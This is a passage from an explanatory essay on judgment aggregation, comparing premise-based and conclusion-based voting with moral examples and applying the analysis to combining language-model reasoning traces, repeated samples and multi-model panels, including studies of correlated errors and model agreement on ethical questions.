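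That advantage is less impressive than it looks, because with premises this unlikely, a group that always said "not wrong" without voting would be right with probability 0.96. List objects to such overall scores for this reason, and compares relying on them to praising a medical test that always comes back negative for a rare disease. It is more informative to measure separately how often a group detects a wrong practice and how often it clears an innocent one. With three voters and equally likely combinations, the premise vote detects wrong practices more often (0.61 against 0.49), while the conclusion vote clears innocent ones more often (0.92 against 0.87). Someone who thinks that needlessly boiling animals that can suffer is much worse than needlessly changing a recipe should therefore prefer the premise vote.

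If voters are a little more competent and judge each premise correctly with probability above √0.5, or about 0.71, they accept two true premises together more often than not, and large groups are right under both procedures. The threshold rises with the number of premises, to 0.79 for three and 0.84 for four. A conclusion vote is therefore riskiest for long arguments in which every step has to be right.

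### Honest voters and strategic voters

A conclusion vote does badly at finding the right reasons because it doesn't ask about them. Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, compare the premise vote with a fairer rival, in which people vote for a complete package of views on the premises and the most popular package wins. If three voters each have a 0.7 probability of being right on each premise, and one of them breaks ties, the winning package is entirely correct with probability 0.565, compared with 0.615 for the premise vote.

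Hartmann and Sprenger prove that, for any number of premises, the premise vote is at least as likely to get every premise right as any other unbiased rule. A rule is unbiased if replacing a premise with its opposite simply reverses the group's answer on that premise. They assume that people vote honestly and independently, and that everyone judges each premise correctly with the same probability, above one half. On these assumptions, the votes best support the majority's answer on each premise, so if all packages of answers were equally likely beforehand, the package of majority answers is the most probable. They then show that an unbiased rule's accuracy doesn't depend on how likely the packages were beforehand, so the result holds even if they weren't equally likely. But the gain over voting on packages is often small, and a premise vote can commit a group to a package that hardly any member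 accepts.

de Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, drop the assumption of honesty. Their voters all want the group to reach the right conclusion, and will vote against their own impression if that helps. In this setting, the premise vote can do at least as well as the conclusion vote in a group of any size, because voters can use it to imitate a conclusion vote by accepting all the premises or rejecting them all. In large groups, however, the advantage almost always becomes negligible.

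In the lobster example, strategic voting can make the conclusion vote reliable. An honest voter says "wrong" with probability 0.49 if the practice is wrong and at most 0.21 if it isn't. Suppose a fifth of those who would honestly say "not wrong" say "wrong" instead. The expected share for "wrong" is then 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.51 = 0.59 if the practice is wrong, and at most 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.37 if it isn't, so the majority in a large group is almost certainly right. Counting honest votes and requiring only 35 percent support for "wrong", instead of a majority, would work equally well. Either correction requires knowing roughly how competent the voters are, which we don't know for disputed moral questions.

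Voters may also want their own verdict to win. In the lobster case, Ben can falsely deny that lobsters suffer to prevent a premise vote from condemning the practice. List reports a proof that if everyone who rejects the conclusion votes against every premise, and everyone who accepts it votes for every premise, the premise vote gives the same result as a conclusion vote. People who answer an ethics survey may do something similar without meaning to. Someone who doesn't want to give up lobster may sincerely come to doubt that lobsters suffer.

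### When the conclusion is easier to judge than the reasons

In the cases so far, each voter has been more likely to be right than wrong about every premise. List also describes the reverse case, in which people can tell that something is wrong but not what. Members of a space agency's safety board may each be likely to notice that a shuttle is unsafe, but unlikely to identify the faulty part. If they vote on one part at a time, they clear every part and therefore declare the shuttle safe.

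Moral judgment may sometimes work like this. Suppose that moving the ventilator is wrong and that each voter recognizes this with probability 0.6. Half of those who recognize it believe the first patient has a right to the machine, and half believe removing it amounts to killing, so each reason gets only about 30 percent of the votes. A large group that votes on the reasons rejects both and permits the move, though it would correctly forbid the move if it voted on the conclusion.

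Whether to vote on the reasons or on the conclusion depends partly on an old dispute in ethics. Some philosophers trust firm intuitions about particular cases more than any general principle that would explain them, which favors voting on the conclusion. Others suspect that such intuitions reflect habit or disgust and prefer to rely on principles, which favors voting on the reasons. The jury theorems cannot settle this dispute, because they take voters' competence on each question as given.

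### Disputed premises and shared errors

Ana, Ben and Clara agreed about which reasons matter, but people who disagree about ethics often don't. Someone might think boiling lobsters alive is wrong because it makes cooks callous, even if lobsters feel nothing. Someone else might accept both premises and still think tradition justifies the practice. Dietrich and List show that their model can include such disputes by treating the connection between the propositions as another question to decide.

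This lengthens the list of premises, which can make the result stranger. Suppose a group votes on whether lobsters can suffer, whether causing such suffering counts against a practice, and whether these two considerations are enough to make the practice wrong. If each of three people rejects a different claim, each claim wins by two votes to one. Voting on the premises then leads to the conclusion that the practice is wrong, although nobody in the group thinks so. On the earlier assumptions, this could still be the right answer, since a voter who is right about each of three true claims with probability 0.7 has only a 0.34 probability of accepting all three. But the group would need to be very confident in those assumptions to overrule all its members.

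The accuracy of a conclusion vote can depend heavily on the assumption that a person's errors on different premises are independent. If r is the correlation between a voter's being right about one premise and being right about the other, a voter with a competence of 0.7 accepts two true premises with probability 0.49 + 0.21r. This exceeds one half once r is above about 0.05, and a large conclusion vote is then almost certainly right. At a competence of 0.6, r would have to exceed 0.58. List notes that if people are always right about both premises or wrong about both, the two procedures never disagree. Some correlation seems likely, since people who care about animals may be more inclined both to believe that lobsters suffer and to think that it matters.

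Shared errors are more dangerous for a premise vote than for a conclusion vote. Suppose that lobsters cannot suffer, but their thrashing in the pot leads 60 percent of people to think they do, and 70 percent correctly think that causing such suffering for a meal would be wrong. In a large group, a majority will accept each premise, so a premise vote wrongly condemns boiling lobsters. If the two beliefs are independent, only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent accept the conclusion, so a conclusion vote gets it right. Hartmann and Sprenger's theorem doesn't apply here, because most people are wrong about whether lobsters suffer.

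Whoever writes the list of premises can also change the result. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that a premise vote may give different answers depending on how far back in the argument people vote. Suppose everyone agrees that lobsters can suffer if they feel either pain or fear, and not otherwise. Ana thinks they feel only pain, Ben thinks they feel only fear, and Clara thinks they feel neither. A vote on "lobsters can suffer" passes by two to one. Separate votes on pain and on fear both fail by one to two, so the group must infer that lobsters can't suffer. The premise vote no longer condemns the practice, though nobody has changed their mind. A conclusion vote does not have this problem, although its result can still depend on how the ballot divides up the possible answers.

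Despite these difficulties, a premise vote separates factual questions from moral ones, which is especially useful in ethics because different people can then answer each kind. Biologists are probably better than the public at judging whether lobsters can suffer, but it is much less clear that they are better at judging whether a good meal could justify that suffering. If biologists later learn more about lobsters, a group that has recorded its view on each premise also knows whether to change its conclusion.

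### Counting the steps in a model's reasoning

A language model usually writes out its reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The most common way to combine many traces is a conclusion vote, which keeps the most frequent final answer. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that this discards any correct steps in traces that end with a wrong answer. Researchers have recently tried to use those steps.

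Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, built the closest equivalent to a premise vote. They collected 12 reasoning traces for each question, three from each of four small open models. Another model split every trace into steps and recorded which earlier steps each step relied on, and the system merged steps that meant the same thing. A factual step's weight is the share of traces that contain it. A later step's weight is the share of traces that contain it, multiplied by the average weight of its premises. If eight of 12 traces contain a step and its premises' weights average 0.5, its weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33. When traces derive the same step from different premises, only the best-supported set of premises counts. The answer with the highest weight wins. The number of traces that reach an answer also affects its weight, so this is not a pure premise vote.

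In one question about US tax law, six traces reached one answer and six reached the opposite. The wrong answer depended on a miscalculation that only two traces contained, so the method gave it less weight and chose the right one. But across seven sets of questions in law, medicine, science and logic, the method was right 69.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.0 percent for a majority vote over the same traces. It corrected a wrong majority 110 times and overturned a correct one 91 times, while using about four times as much text. It helped most when the vote was tied and on questions that required expert knowledge.

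The gain is far smaller than in the example with 11 voters, where the premise vote scored 0.925 and the conclusion vote 0.861. One likely reason is that the steps in a trace are not independent. If a model misreads the question at the start, the mistake affects every later step, and these correlated errors reduce the difference between the two procedures. A model might also settle on an answer early and then write steps that lead to it. It would then resemble the voters who accept or reject every premise depending on the conclusion they want, and counting its steps would add little to counting its answers.

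We can check reasoning steps instead of counting them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. They arrange traces in a tree, where traces that begin with the same steps share a trunk and split where their reasoning diverges. At each split, another model, the auditor, compares the next few steps on each branch and picks the better-supported branch. They trained the auditor not to favor a branch just because more traces follow it. In one arithmetic problem about pizzas, the auditor rejected a popular line of reasoning that mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes, and another that added a person who wasn't in the problem.

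Across four systems for combining models and four sets of test questions, auditing was more accurate than majority vote by about 3.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues separately examined questions on which a correct minority had been outvoted. The auditor recovered the right answer in 65 percent of these cases on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and in 82 percent on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. Where the majority was already right, the auditor kept the right answer in 97 percent of cases on GSM8K and 92 percent on the competition problems. Auditing therefore gets more answers right than majority vote if, among problems where some trace is right, a correct minority is outvoted on more than about 4 percent of the arithmetic problems or about 9 percent of the competition problems.

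These results come from small models with at most eight billion parameters, and the benefit was smaller for stronger models. On the arithmetic problems, auditing added 3.3 to 4.1 points for the weakest model tested and less than one point for the strongest. Auditing also can't help when every trace makes the same mistake, because there is no better branch to choose.

A panel of auditors can be too lenient if it decides by majority. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had panels of different models look for defects in reasoning traces. When a majority had to agree that a trace was defective, the panels found only 38 to 63 percent of the defective traces, although their accusations were correct more often than under the two other rules tested. A single faulty step makes a trace defective, and a majority vote misses that step if most panel members overlook it. Requiring fewer votes would catch more defects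 but also produce more false alarms.

We could use either method on the lobster question, but for different purposes. Parulekar and colleagues' method needs no answer key, and it would show whether runs that reach different verdicts on boiling lobsters disagree about the animals' capacity to suffer or about what a meal can justify. In a study with 18 people, participants who saw the merged steps were faster at finding where two answers diverged than those who saw vote tallies or debate transcripts, and about as accurate. An auditor could catch contradictions and false claims about lobster biology. But Yang and colleagues trained theirs on questions with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for whether a meal can justify suffering. If two traces diverge only on that premise, the auditor's choice between them only adds another verdict to those being combined.

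## Sampling one model many times and polling several models

A simpler alternative to merging or auditing reasoning steps is to count final answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency. Researchers prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. They have it answer the same question many times, with some randomness so that the reasoning varies. They then ignore the reasoning and keep the most common answer.

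Suppose we ask a model five times for the price of seven tickets at 12 euros each, with a 10 percent discount. Three traces end with 75.60 euros, one leaves out the discount and ends with 84, and one multiplies incorrectly and ends with 74.60. The most common answer is correct despite the two errors.

In the 2022 experiments, self-consistency improved on a single chain-of-thought answer for all four language models and on every task, including school arithmetic, without further training. Those models often made slips in long calculations. Newer models make fewer, so voting has fewer errors to correct. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, sampled the open model Qwen3-235B 12 times on each arithmetic problem in GSM8K. The most common answer was right on 96.7 percent of the problems, and at least one sample was right on 97.9 percent, so even a perfect way of choosing among the samples would have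 added only 1.2 percentage points.

### What more samples converge to

The law of large numbers applies to samples as it does to voters. With enough samples, the model's most likely answer almost certainly wins, with a share close to the model's probability of giving it. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves this and notes that neither the winning answer nor its final share depends on which answer is correct. In the ventilator example, the 91 yes answers show that the model answers yes about 91 percent of the time with this wording and temperature. Ten thousand runs would measure that percentage more precisely.

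Small samples also make a model look more decided than it is, because the most common answer is often ahead partly by luck. If a model says yes 60 percent of the time, the most common answer among three samples gets 76 percent of the votes on average.

As more samples are added, the vote's accuracy on a set of questions approaches the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* with 13 open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters on five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. They estimated how often each model gives each answer to each question, and used these frequencies to predict the accuracy of votes among up to 30 samples. Their predictions were off by 0.48 points on average.

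In this experiment, going from 2 samples to 30 on GSM8K raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 points. The share of problems on which at least one sample was right rose much more, from 34 percent with one sample to 54 percent with 30. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this share coverage and explain why it is easy to mistake for progress. Adding samples can't lower coverage, but coverage is useful only to someone who can recognize the right answer among the samples. A programmer can run each candidate program against tests, and a proof assistant can check each proof. On the ventilator question, coverage reaches 100 percent as soon as one run says yes and another says no, but this doesn't show which answer is right.

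Fortuna and Bertalanič also prove a limit on what voting can gain or lose. If a sample answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, an unlimited vote moves that probability to 1 or 0, whichever is nearer, so the change is the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is never more than 2p(1 − p). Averaging over all the questions gives

|accuracy of an unlimited vote − average competence| ≤ 2 × a(1 − a)(1 − ρ)

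where a is the average competence and ρ is the error correlation that arises because p varies between questions. If a is 0.7 and ρ is 0.8, voting can raise or lower accuracy by at most 8.4 points. In the experiment, ρ averaged 0.78 and the actual gains used only a fraction of what the formula allows.

A high ρ here means that a model tends to get a given question right almost every time or wrong almost every time. Most of the models had to answer before explaining, so their samples had little reasoning in which to diverge. Going from one sample to 30 changed these models' scores by between −1 and +1 points. Two models reasoned first regardless of the prompt. Their samples varied more, and their scores rose by 7.2 and 2.8 points with 30 samples. Self-consistency therefore depends on a model making different mistakes in different reasoning traces.

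As with human voters, adding more samples can make voting less accurate when some of the questions are misleading. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which the accuracy of voting with GPT-3.5 first rose and then fell as the number of calls grew.

### When wrong answers scatter

A correct answer can win with far fewer than half of the votes if the wrong answers are all different. Suppose a model is right with probability p. When it is wrong, it gives one tempting answer with probability s, and otherwise makes one of many rare mistakes. In a large sample, the correct answer gets a share p of the votes and the tempting answer gets (1 − p) × s. The correct answer wins if

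p > s / (1 + s)

| Share of errors that go to one tempting answer (s) | Competence needed for a correct vote |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | above 0.17 |
| 0.50 | above 0.33 |
| 0.80 | above 0.44 |
| 1.00 | above 0.50 |

On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and competence must exceed one half, as Condorcet assumed. The required competence is lower for mathematics problems because slips in a calculation can lead to many different numbers. Misunderstandings are more likely to lead to the same wrong number. In the ticket example, everyone who forgets the discount gets 84 euros.

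Wrong answers cluster even in mathematics. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and did the same for AIME, a harder American competition. On MATH, the most frequent answer was wrong on 4 to 26 percent of the problems, depending on the model, and on those problems a single wrong answer made up 65 to 87 percent of the wrong responses. On AIME, the most frequent answer was wrong on 4 to 76 percent of the problems. The errors on those problems were more scattered, with the leading wrong answer making up only 20 to 63 percent of the wrong responses, but the correct answer was still less common than the leading wrong one.

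Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but not necessarily the vote more accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 for one seven-billion-parameter model, coverage increased but the vote's accuracy stayed the same, as the additional variety went into wrong answers.

### Voting when a system cannot check its answers

The main experiment by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues concerns questions that have known answers but no quick test that a system could apply by itself. They used four sets of yes-or-no questions:

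- 100 factual questions from a set called BoolQ.
- 100 short everyday scenarios from Com2Sense, where the question is whether the scenario makes sense.
- 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam.
- 100 forecasting questions about events that took place after the models' training data ended.

Five open models answered each question 25 times at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 times at 1.0. The models ranged from Gemma-3-4B, with four billion parameters, to Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at a temperature of 1.0, first for single samples on average and then for the majority answer among the 25.

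| Model | Facts | Common sense | Expert questions | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 → 61.0 | not reported | 27.3 → 28.7 | 52.6 → 53.8 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74.0 → 79.9 | 62.5 → 38.9 | 10.1 → 11.7 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 80.1 → 80.0 | 65.0 → 41.2 | 11.7 → 8.7 | 49.3 → 45.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 → 77.0 | 51.7 → 28.3 | 28.2 → 25.1 | 49.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 → 69.9 | 75.6 → 77.1 | 21.4 → 20.2 | 51.8 → 52.1 |

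Most of the differences were close to zero, and the largest gain was about six points, for GPT-oss-20B on factual questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also pooled the answers of all five models at a temperature of 1.0, which gave 125 votes per question. Neither this pooled vote nor four more elaborate ways of combining the same answers was consistently more accurate than a single sample.

Condorcet's theorem predicts a gain from voting when voters are usually right, and of the four sets, only the factual questions resemble that case. On the forecasts, single samples were right about half the time, so a vote had hardly any knowledge to amplify. On the expert questions, the models did far worse than a coin flip would. Humanity's Last Exam had left out questions that leading models of the time could already answer, which favors questions that mislead models. With 100 questions, each majority's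 score is uncertain by about eight to ten points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

The sharp falls in accuracy on common-sense questions are hard to explain. A majority can do much worse than a single sample only if it is often wrong by a narrow margin. GPT-oss-20B scored 62.5 percent with single samples and 38.9 percent with majorities, so on the questions the majority got wrong, an average of at least 39 percent of the samples must have been right. With margins that narrow, the leading answer should often change from one batch of 25 samples to the next, but on the common-sense questions it differed between the two temperatures in only 1.5 percent of cases. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues don't explain the falls, and a scoring fault seems possible, so these three results deserve little weight.

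Moderate changes in temperature rarely change which answer wins. Across all four sets, the leading answer changed with the temperature in 2.9 percent of 1,575 cases, ranging from 0.4 percent for Gemma-3-4B to 6.6 percent for GPT-oss-20B.

The researchers tested whether models agree only because they have learned the same facts by giving them 10,000 prompts, each containing 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. Two models that both favor C would agree fairly often, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for such preferences. It is 0 if two models agree only as often as their separate letter preferences would predict, and 1 if they always agree. Some pairs reached about 0.35, so those models must have been responding in similar ways to particular strings. The test doesn't measure how much this similarity affects answers to meaningful questions, but it shows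 that models can agree even when no answer is correct.

The version for a 2026 machine learning conference, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, recommends against treating agreement among AI systems as proof, though agreement may still help flag questions that need further checking.

### Different models, same mistakes

The most obvious remedy for one model's blind spots is to ask other models. Whether this works depends on how much their mistakes differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards, which record many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions, and a set of job applications that 20 models rated.

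Across all pairs of models on the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed one third of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

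Models from the same company, or built on the same base model, shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, the researchers' statistical model implies that when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74 percent. Replacing weak models with strong ones therefore reduces the number of mistakes but makes the remaining ones more alike.

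However, even people who had never met would often pick the same wrong option, and more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If those who err choose among three wrong options with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two of them agree 46 percent of the time. Faulty answer keys may also explain part of the pattern among accurate models. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error, and such cases make up a larger part of the apparent errors as models improve. A tempting option leads many voters to the same error and so spoils a vote just as shared training would, whereas a faulty key only makes the vote look worse than it is.

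The 60 percent figure also differs from the error correlation ρ. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while ρ measures how much they tend to be wrong on the same questions. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so only ρ matters.

Liu measured ρ for three kinds of panel on five sets of math and science problems. ρ averaged 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of different sizes from the same family, and 0.47 between models from different companies. By the formula for the effective number of voters, samples from one model then count as at most 1.5 independent voters, and models from different companies as at most 2.1, however large the panel.

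### When a panel beats its members

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 percent correctly. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent, and four models did better individually. The researchers conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who knows which model is best. But the models averaged 74.6 percent, so the vote was almost ten points more accurate than a model picked at random.

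If the models had erred independently, their majority vote would have been more accurate than even the best model. Fifteen independent voters who are each right 74.6 percent of the time have a correct majority about 98 percent of the time. The models' vote fell short of that because they shared errors. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

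At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the group "knows" the answer but cannot pick it out. The figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because each question had four options, and at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same pattern with two panels of five open models. They chose the first panel as the best combination of their stronger models and tested it on questions they had not used to choose it. The models in the second panel had seven or eight billion parameters, and each came from a different developer.

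| Panel | Average member | Vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models on Colombian law | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Best combination of five open models | 61.0% | 83.2% | 86.8% |
| Five small open models | 31.9% | 39.8% | 42.3% |

Unequal skill explains part of the shortfall. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question independently. The best is right with probability b and the other two with probability c each. The vote differs from the best model's answer only when both of the others disagree with it. They correct it with probability (1 − b) × c² and wrongly overrule it with probability b × (1 − c)². The vote is more accurate than the best model only if

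c / (1 − c) > √(b / (1 − b))

If the best of three models is right 90 percent of the time, a majority vote beats it only when the other two are each right more than 75 percent of the time, assuming those two are equally accurate and all three err independently. Shared errors raise this threshold, because the other two can correct the best model only when both are right and it is wrong. A larger panel of independent models would lower it.

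The best results for panels come from Liu's comparison with self-consistency. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. A panel of three models from other companies (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates. The panel method chose the candidate whose final answer matched the most panel answers, while self-consistency chose the most common answer among the 12.

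| Problems | Self-consistency | Panel | At least one candidate right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (674 olympiad problems) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (500 competition problems) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions on many subjects) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

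The panel did better on every set where self-consistency left room for improvement, although the gain on GPQA could be due to chance. The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to six problems. Scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro were below 50 percent, far lower than these models usually achieve, which suggests a problem with the prompts or the grading. The olympiad result is the most convincing because both the set and the gain are large.

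Self-consistency used only Qwen3-235B's own answers, whereas the panel drew on three other models, some of which may have been better at these problems. When the four models voted on AIME 2024 directly, leaving out Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3.2 raised accuracy from 70 to 77 percent, while leaving out Claude or Kimi lowered it to 50 percent. A user who knew this beforehand would have trusted Claude and Kimi more. Liu accepts that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members' skills are very unequal. On a set of programming problems, the panel's choice was right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for its best member.

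To separate variety from skill, Liu also compared votes among different models with votes among repeated samples of each of those models, keeping average accuracy equal. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on AIME 2024. On GPQA and the 2025 AIME problems, they ranged from 0.8 points less accurate to 3.6 points more accurate. Variety alone can therefore help, but the only large effect was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems.

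These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare panels with different things. Liu compares a panel with repeated samples of one member, while Manrique and colleagues compare it with the best member. Someone who has an answer key can find the best model and use it alone. Moral questions have no answer key, so the fairer comparison is with a member picked at random, and panels did better than that in all three rows of the earlier table. However, a large panel would do worse than a random member on a set of mostly misleading questions.

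### What a unanimous panel tells us

A panel can be useful even when its vote adds little accuracy, because its disagreements show which questions need a closer look. Liu's four models all agreed on 85 percent of the MATH-500 problems and were right on 99.5 percent of those. They all agreed on only 13 percent of the GPQA questions and were right on 77 percent of those.

Liu calculates how often a whole panel makes the same mistake. If each of M models is right with probability p on a particular problem, and a fraction s of their errors go to the same tempting answer, the probability that all of them give that answer is

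sᴹ × (1 − p)ᴹ

averaged over the problems. With four models, p = 0.7 and s = 0.5 on every problem, this would be only about 0.05 percent. But p varies, and the hard problems contribute almost all of the total. On a problem where p is 0.1 and s is 0.9, the four models agree on the tempting answer 43 percent of the time. Adding models makes a unanimous mistake less likely on such a problem, but it also makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

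Liu's panel was unanimous but marked wrong on 6 of the 198 GPQA questions. On two of them, the models were right and the grading was wrong. On one of the other four, all the models gave an energy per mole, as chemistry textbooks usually do, while the answer key gave it per gram. On another, they all linked a radio signal to its best-known source and missed the one the question was about. A widespread convention had misled every model in the same way, so counting their votes could not have revealed the error.

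The experiments provide less evidence about the strongest models. Liu repeated the main comparison with a panel of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, and the gains over self-consistency were about as large as before. But Qwen3-235B still generated the candidate solutions, so the result doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4.8 would do better with the panel's help than alone. All the models in these studies are also older than the best ones at the end of 2026. If the trend that Kim and colleagues found has continued, the newest models make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common.

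### Averaging estimates and forecasts

When answers are numbers, errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they did at Galton's cattle fair. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, tested whether this happens with repeated samples. They asked 15 open models 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated roughly, and measured each error in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of one.

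Each error has two parts, the model's average error on that question and the sample's deviation from that average. Averaging many samples removes the deviations but not the model's average error. For a typical model, differences in average error between questions accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in errors. Averaging 30 samples therefore reduced the typical error by only 1.7 percent. If the models had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. All 15 models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones, so averaging across models does not cancel this part of the error either.

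The evidence on combining different models is inconsistent. In the earlier experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič, the average of five small models from different developers was off by 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for the best single model. In the later experiment, which used more models and asked them to reason explicitly, none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than the best team made from a single model.

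Testing models on forecasts raises a further problem, because a model may have read about the outcome during training. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for the probabilities of events on a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Douven scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. On 94 questions whose outcomes became known after all the models' training had ended, the average of the 15 forecasts favored the correct outcome 51 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. It was also overconfident, and its score of 0.313 was worse than that of always saying 50 percent.

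Douven then used 160 earlier questions to learn how much weight to give each model's forecast. With these weights, the combined forecast scored 0.241 on the 94 new questions, better than any single model but only slightly better than always saying 50 percent. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so the combined forecast fell when their forecasts rose. Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get larger weights, positive or negative, while individual accuracy made almost no difference. A hospital could learn such weights for forecasts of patients' survival, since it eventually finds out who survived, but it has no comparable record of which past decisions about ventilators were morally right.

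## How models agree on ethical and philosophical questions

We can measure agreement even without a record of which verdicts were right. Researchers have compared models' verdicts on ethics and philosophy with those of other models, with people's, and with the same model's when a question is repeated or reworded. They usually find that models agree with each other more than people do. This may be because models find the right answers more often, or because something they have in common sways them all the same way.

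### Models answering for themselves

The philosopher David Freeborn gave various models the questions from Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey and treated the answers as the models' own positions. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, most of the models often agreed on questions that divide philosophers. This surprised Freeborn, because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different. The models favored vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, while the surveyed philosophers favored eating meat by 48 to 45 percent. Freeborn also found that the models' views resemble those of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money.

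How much models agree depends on the case. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, put five classic dilemmas to models from eight companies. All eight said that a man may steal an unaffordable drug to save his wife's life. Seven would divert the trolley, and six of those seven refused to push a man off the footbridge. But when they had to leave one of nine people out of a lifeboat, four left out an artist, three a grandmother and one a sailor.

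In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) tested eight models from six companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models answered 42 questions, ten times each, on subjects such as human nature, knowledge, the source of morality and the purpose of life. For about half of the 119 positions offered, either every model took the position every time or no model ever did. All eight called society unjust and were optimistic about whether life is worth living. They disagreed most on a few questions, such as whether morality has a transcendent source and whether tradition is a source of knowledge. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed collectivism.

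It is hard to say whether "about half" is a lot, because there are no human results for comparison and a position that no model takes counts as agreement. A survey with many implausible options would therefore produce a high figure. Human results do exist for a second questionnaire, whose 18 statements about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive had already been rated by 5,171 adults. The models' scores varied less than people's and were lower on average on all four scales.

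The closest agreement appears in a comparison of five American and five Chinese models. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 situations in which people had asked for advice online. They had the models choose among actions that each expressed a different value, such as security, achievement or benevolence, and counted how often each model chose each of ten values. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, while the correlations for pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

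Two features of the study exaggerate this contrast. A profile is a set of totals, so two models can have the same profile and still choose differently in many situations. Also, each of the 47 participants answered only about 107 questions, while most models answered 15,000, so chance affected people's profiles far more. Still, the average participant's profile correlated at 0.99 with the average model's. The ten models ranked values much as the average participant did, and their rankings varied less than those of individual participants.

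### Models imitating philosophers

Other researchers ask models to predict what particular people would say, then check the predictions against the answers those people have already given. If the predictions agree where the philosophers don't, some of the predictions are wrong. The same agreement in Freeborn's test might not be an error, since the models could be agreeing on a view that philosophers ought to accept.

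In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) had models answer 100 questions from the PhilPapers Survey in the role of 277 professional philosophers, one at a time. For each philosopher, the models received a public profile with details such as the person's specialties and where and when they earned their doctorate. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models, and a version of one of the small models that Shi and Haupt had trained further.

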